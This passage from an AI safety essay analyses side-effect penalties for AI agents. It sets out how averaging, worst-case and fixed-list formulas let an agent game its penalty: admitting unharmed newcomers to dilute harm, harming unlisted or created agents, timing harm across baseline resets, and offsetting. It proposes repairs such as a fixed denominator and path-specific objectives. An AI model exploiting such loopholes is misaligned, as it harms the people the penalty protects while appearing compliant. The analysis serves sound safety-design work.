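How much this matters depends on how often the designer can readjust the weight. In their experiments on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 for each agent and chose one. A designer who repeats this search in every building can use a total penalty. A company that sells the same robot to a thousand dormitories probably can't repeat the search for each one, and more people may also move into a building while the robot is working there.

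A total also lets many small losses outweigh one terrible one. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who holds that most people would think one premature death worse than moderate headaches for any number of people. But if a headache counts as a loss at all, enough headaches add up to more than a death. The paper therefore adds a flat penalty to the total when the average harm in an identifiable group exceeds the average across everyone by more than a set amount. A group can be a single person, so a large enough flat penalty makes one death count for more than a great many headaches.

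Those averages could bring dilution back. Suppose the groups are the floors of a dormitory, the victim shares a floor with one other student, and the flat penalty applies when the gap exceeds 30 points. The average loss is 50 on that floor and 10 overall, so the gap is 40. If the AI moves two unharmed newcomers onto the floor, the floor's average falls to 25 and the overall average to 8.3, so the gap shrinks to about 17 and the flat penalty no longer applies. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by requiring the designer to identify the groups in advance. They also suggest treating every small set of people as a group. The victim alone then counts as a group with an average loss of 100, and adding unharmed people only widens the gap.

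Heitzig and Potham use a sum instead of an average, and its parameter ξ protects the worst-off. They prove that if one person loses their last choice between two options, no gain to k other people who started with the same choice can make up for it, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. That covers one other person when ξ is 1 and seven when ξ is 3. In 2025, they had already recommended setting ξ to at least 1 to protect this last bit of power.

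Because their score is the logarithm of a sum, the same harm lowers it less when more people are present. If everyone has 8 options and ξ is 1, leaving one person with a single option lowers the score by 0.77 in a group of ten and by 0.43 in a group of twenty. The AI can't gain by bringing in the extra ten people, because their arrival alone lowers the score by 1. But if they are there for some other reason, harming someone lowers the AI's score less than it would have without them.

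### Counting only the worst losses

If the penalty is based on the largest loss to any one agent instead of the average loss, adding unaffected agents doesn't lower it. But once one of ten bystanders has lost 100 points, the AI can take 100 points from each of the other nine without increasing its penalty.

The worst-case formula of Alamdari and colleagues scores the lowest value anyone has, so it can leave people unprotected even before the AI has harmed anyone. Suppose one student's value is 0 whatever the robot does, and nobody else's can fall below 0. The lowest value is then 0 in every outcome, so the formula gives the robot no reason to consider the others. A penalty on the largest loss handles this case better, because a student who was always at 0 hasn't lost anything.

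Averaging over the worst-off fifth, which looks like a compromise between the largest loss and the ordinary average, still allows dilution, because a fifth of a larger group is more people. With ten bystanders, the worst-off fifth is the victim and one other agent, so the average is 50. With twenty, it is the victim and three others, so the average is 25.

This average takes longer to dilute when there are many victims. If five of the ten bystanders have each lost 100 points, it stays at 100 until the group has more than twenty-five members, so the AI needs more than fifteen newcomers to lower its penalty. But the AI can also take 100 points from each of the other five bystanders without increasing its penalty. Averaging over the two worst-off agents, however large the group, stops the dilution completely, but once two agents have lost 100 points each, taking 100 points from a third doesn't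 raise the penalty.

Averaging only over harmed agents still allows dilution, because adding slightly harmed agents lowers the average. Ignoring small losses doesn't solve this. If the formula ignores losses below 5 points and one agent loses 100, adding ten agents who lose exactly 5 each lowers the average from 100 to 13.6.

### A fixed list of people

A designer can keep the average but take it only over people listed in advance, as Hibbard does with the humans alive when the AI is created. Nothing that happens to a newcomer then affects the penalty.

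If the robot chef admits ten students and ruins all their food, they lose 1,000 points between them and the penalty doesn't change.

Counting only effects on listed people stops dilution, but it can also give the AI a new reason to admit people, since it can harm unlisted people without penalty. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut worth 6 points by using up one student's ingredients. It won't use a listed student's ingredients, because that carries a penalty of 10. But it can lose 3 points by unlocking the door, let in an unlisted student from another floor, use that student's ingredients and come out 3 points ahead.

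### A fixed denominator

The last repair in the table counts everyone's losses but fixes the number that divides them:

penalty = β × (total loss of everyone, newcomers included) / (number of agents at the start)

"Everyone" has to include original bystanders who have since left or died, or the AI could lower its penalty by getting rid of a victim. Adding unharmed newcomers doesn't lower the penalty, because it changes neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction. In the standard case, a newcomer who loses 1 point adds 0.1 to the penalty, just as one of the original ten would, so the robot gains nothing by shifting harm between them.

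The formula also keeps the scale that made averaging attractive. It is equivalent to using a total whose weight is automatically set in each building to β divided by the starting number.

No measure based only on the losses can stay the same when the population and its victims grow in proportion, stay the same when unharmed agents join, and still rise when more agents are harmed. Dividing the total loss by the number of agents present at the start meets all three conditions because it also uses that starting number. Suppose a kitchen starts with two students and one loses 100 points. The penalty is 100/2, or 50. If another kitchen starts with four students and two of them lose 100 points each, the penalty is 200/4, which is also 50. Unharmed students who join later change neither penalty, but if a second student in the first kitchen loses 100 points, its penalty rises to 100.

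Here, two groups with the same losses can get different penalties, which the proof of the conflict assumed could not happen. If a newcomer enters the two-student kitchen and loses 100 points, and an unharmed student leaves the four-student kitchen, both kitchens have two victims and one unharmed student. The penalty is 100 in the first kitchen but still 50 in the second.

So the same loss counts for more in a place that started small. If the kitchen opens with ten students and the university later assigns ninety more to it, a noisy repair that takes 1 point from each student carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1. The formula is then as overcautious as one that uses the total loss. Harm to one person still counts for very little in a place that started large.

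A fixed denominator also gives the AI a mild reason to keep people out. If the robot expects each extra student to lose half a point in small accidents, admitting ten of them adds 0.5 to its penalty. With an ordinary average, admitting them would lower the penalty in the standard case from 10 to 5.25.

### When to count the starting number

This repair works only if the designer counts the population at the start. A stepwise inaction baseline resets at every step, so a designer using one might also recount the population each time. The AI could then add agents first and do the harm afterwards.

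| Step | What the AI does | Loss | Penalty with a new count at each step | Penalty with the original count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admits ninety students | 0 | 0/10 = 0 | 0/10 = 0 |
| 2 | Ruins one student's food | 100 | 100/100 = 1 | 100/10 = 10 |

If the AI loses 0.01 points for each student it admits, the plan's deductions total 1.9 points when the count is updated at each step, so taking a shortcut worth 6 points still raises its score. With the original count, the deductions total 10.9 points, and the AI scores higher by doing nothing.

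Krakovna and colleagues found a similar fault in how such baselines treat delayed harm. In their example, an AI has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the AI does nothing, so a baseline that resets at every step includes the broken vase and gives the AI no reason to close the door.

Designers usually add a forecast to these baselines. At each step, the forecast compares what would follow from the AI's action with what would follow from inaction. In the example, this penalizes the AI for opening the door but still doesn't encourage it to close the door, because the penalty is the same either way. A forecast wouldn't detect the ninety students, because if the robot admits them and then does nothing, nobody loses anything.

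Krakovna and colleagues recommend starting the baseline at the beginning of the episode and keeping the AI inactive throughout. The vase is intact in that baseline, so the AI has a reason to close the door. The drawback is offsetting, as when an AI rescues a vase and then puts it back on the conveyor belt. They suggest rewarding the AI for every state in which the vase is safe instead of for the act of rescuing it, so that it would lose the reward by putting the vase back.

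Each episode in these experiments is a single task, but a robot in a dormitory may do thousands. If the designer takes a new count at the start of each task, a robot that plans ahead can unlock the door on Monday and do the harm on Tuesday. The designer therefore has to keep using the count taken when the robot was first deployed.

If the deployment lasts for years, that count will go out of date. The designer could instead project how many people would be present if the AI never acted. The projection would include the ninety students the university assigned to the kitchen but not the ones the robot let in. It has to start from information that predates the AI's actions, because a projection based on who is in the kitchen now would include the people the robot let in.

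If the projection follows events closely enough to include the visitors to a conference, the robot can again do the standard harm for a smaller penalty while the conference lasts. A designer could smooth the projection, for example by using the yearly average, to keep most of the benefit of an up-to-date number without giving the robot a reason to wait for a crowd.

"Never acts" can also be hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues cite earlier work that defines doing nothing as switching the AI off, but point out that this is hard to represent where the AI has no "do nothing" action. If some students use the kitchen only because the robot cooks there, the projected number of students without the robot is smaller than the number there on any normal day. A smaller denominator makes the penalty stricter, so this error is at least on the side of caution.

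### Making population size irrelevant to the reward

Fixing the denominator is a simple case of a more general technique. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove an AI's incentive to influence "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do damage. When the AI evaluates an action, it uses the value the delicate part would have had under some default action, so it earns nothing by influencing that part.

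In one example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the AI evaluates each plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the AI takes the short way.

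The number of students in the kitchen can play the same role as the person's position. The robot's actions still affect its penalty through the losses they cause, but their effect on the number of students earns it nothing. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose the substitute value, and each corresponds to a way of choosing a denominator:

- Keep the current value, which for the kitchen would be the starting count.
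- Apply a rule for how the value normally changes, such as 3% more students each year.
- Simulate what would happen under a default policy, such as doing nothing.

They consider the simulation the most principled choice, provided that the designer can simulate the whole system well enough.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same kind of causal diagram to prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its reward. Once the number of students no longer affects the penalty, the robot might still unlock the door, perhaps because newcomers help with the cooking, but it can't be doing so to lower the average.

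The designer has to decide how much to treat as delicate. Treating only the number in the denominator as delicate gives the fixed denominator again. Treating the whole population as delicate would be riskier, because the AI would evaluate each action as if nobody had arrived, left or died. It would have no incentive to get rid of a victim, who would stay in the calculation, but it would also have no incentive to prevent a fatal gas leak, because people who died would still count as present.

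Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. Their method removes the incentive to influence the delicate part but doesn't prevent side effects on it, so it is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. People's survival isn't stable in this sense when a robot works with gas.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the toy news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty, which determines who visits. With the method, interests drifted more slowly, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Loyalty changed about as much as it had without the method, as they intended. The results are encouraging for the technique, but the experiment doesn't test it on a counted population,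 because loyalty is the part of the simulation most like one and wasn't treated as delicate.

When effects unfold over several steps, the designer can't determine from experiments alone how much of an effect runs through the delicate part, and so needs a simulation or further assumptions. A fixed denominator avoids this difficulty because the designer only has to set it to 10.

### Leaving out agents that the AI made

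A designer mainly worried about helper programs might leave every agent the AI created out of the average. Starting a thousand subagents would then no longer lower an office assistant's penalty. The robot chef could still lower its penalty by unlocking the door to the students outside, because it didn't create them. The rule also requires a record of who created whom. If the assistant persuades its user to start the helpers, or if one helper starts the rest, the designer has to decide whether the assistant created them.

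The main objection is that some of the excluded agents might matter morally, and the penalty would not protect them. As with a fixed list, the AI would have a reason to direct harm towards them. An AI that wanted to test a painful procedure could create ten minds and take 100 points from each without penalty.

The designer can avoid much of this problem by leaving created agents out of the count but including their losses, as a fixed denominator does. The ten minds would then add 1,000 points to the total loss and, if there were ten agents at the start, 100 points to the penalty. A helper program that nothing can harm would add nothing to the total loss or the count, so the designer wouldn't need to decide whether it matters morally. But this only works if the designer can say how much a created agent has lost.

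### What can a created agent lose?

If created agents always have a loss of zero, as in the standard case, the AI can create a miserable one without penalty.

The definition of harm that Beckers and colleagues propose offers a way around this, because it compares the outcome with a default level that the designer chooses:

harm = (the default level or what the agent would have had under an alternative, whichever is lower) − (what the agent actually has)

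A negative result counts as zero, and when there are several alternatives, the definition uses the one that gives the largest harm. In the paper's example, the customary tip on Alice's restaurant bill is $20, but she has only $5 with her. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by $4, because $5 was the most she could have left. If she has $30 and leaves the customary $20, she doesn't harm the waiter, although she could have left more.

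Suppose the designer sets the default for created agents at 5. An AI that creates an agent with a value of 3 then causes a loss of 2, even if it could have given the agent 8. The AI must not be able to influence the default. If the designer set it at the average value of everyone present, the AI could lower it by admitting people who were badly off. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes this point about default levels in general, though it measures harm against a default action instead.

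Counting created agents' losses can discourage an AI from creating good lives. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies, examines theories on which an act that harms nobody is always permissible. Under the simplest of these theories, people should minimize total harm. A person's harm is usually how much worse off they are than they would be under the available option that is best for them. Campbell applies this theory to a case devised by Jacob Ross.

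| Option | Anne's well-being | Bob's well-being | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Never exists | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

Option 2 looks like the best choice, because it is better for Anne than option 1 and gives Bob a good life. But Bob's life would be even better in option 3, so option 2 counts as harming him by 990 points, and the theory therefore requires option 1. If option 3 weren't available, option 2 would harm nobody and the theory would require it. An AI penalized for total loss measured this way would leave Anne at 1 and create nobody because option 3 is available, even though it should never take that option. Dividing the totals by a fixed starting number wouldn't help, since their order would stay the same.

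A default level can prevent this. If the default is 10, option 2 causes no harm because Bob's 10 points match the default, while option 1 still harms Anne by 9 points. This works as long as the default is below 19. Above that, Bob's shortfall in option 2 exceeds Anne's in option 1, and the AI again prefers not to create him.

No choice of default removes every difficulty, because Campbell proves that any theory that always permits harmless acts must conflict with at least one of four other plausible principles. In simplified form, they are:

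- It is wrong to give everyone who exists a bad life if another option would give those people, and some additional people, equally good lives.
- Avoiding harm to one person can't require an act that harms the same person even more.
- A permissible act can't cause unlimited extra harm to each of an unlimited number of extra people.
- In every situation, at least one option is permissible.

The proof uses a choice that affects a woman called Ella and a large number of people who may or may not exist.

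| Option | Ella's well-being | Well-being of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | Never exist |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

If only options 1 and 3 are available, option 1 is permissible because it harms nobody. Adding option 2 shouldn't make option 3 required, because option 3 is even worse for Ella than option 1. So option 1 or option 2 must be permissible. But option 1 gives the only person who exists a bad life, when option 2 would give everyone a good one. And option 2 leaves each of the others 999 points worse off than they could have been. If there are enough of them, and their lives in option 3 are good enough, the limit on harm rules out option 2 as well.

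An AI that minimizes a penalty never faces a dilemma, because some option always has the lowest penalty, but it has to violate one of the other principles. Which one it violates depends on how the designer counts created agents' losses. If the designer measures those losses against the best available option, option 1 has a total loss of 10, option 3 has 11, and option 2 has 999 for each additional person. The AI chooses option 1, in which the only person who exists has a bad life. If created agents can't lose anything, option 2 has a loss of 0 and the AI chooses it, however many people could have been much better off.

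Violating the limit on harm seems the better choice for a side-effect penalty, since the AI then does what is best for Ella, who exists whatever it does. Campbell also considers this principle the least bad of the four to give up, but still thinks giving it up has a serious drawback. In one of his examples, Josie can have a well-being of 101 while a crowd of new people have 1 each, or she and all of them can have 99. Giving absolute priority to people who exist anyway requires the first option, which Campbell thinks is wrong even if there is only one new person.

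A designer could set the default for created agents at the level where a life is neither good nor bad. The AI would then incur a penalty for creating miserable agents but not for creating good lives that could have been better, so it would choose option 2 in both tables. But a created agent would have little protection above that level. The AI could create someone with a well-being of 1,000 and later reduce that well-being to 1 without any penalty.
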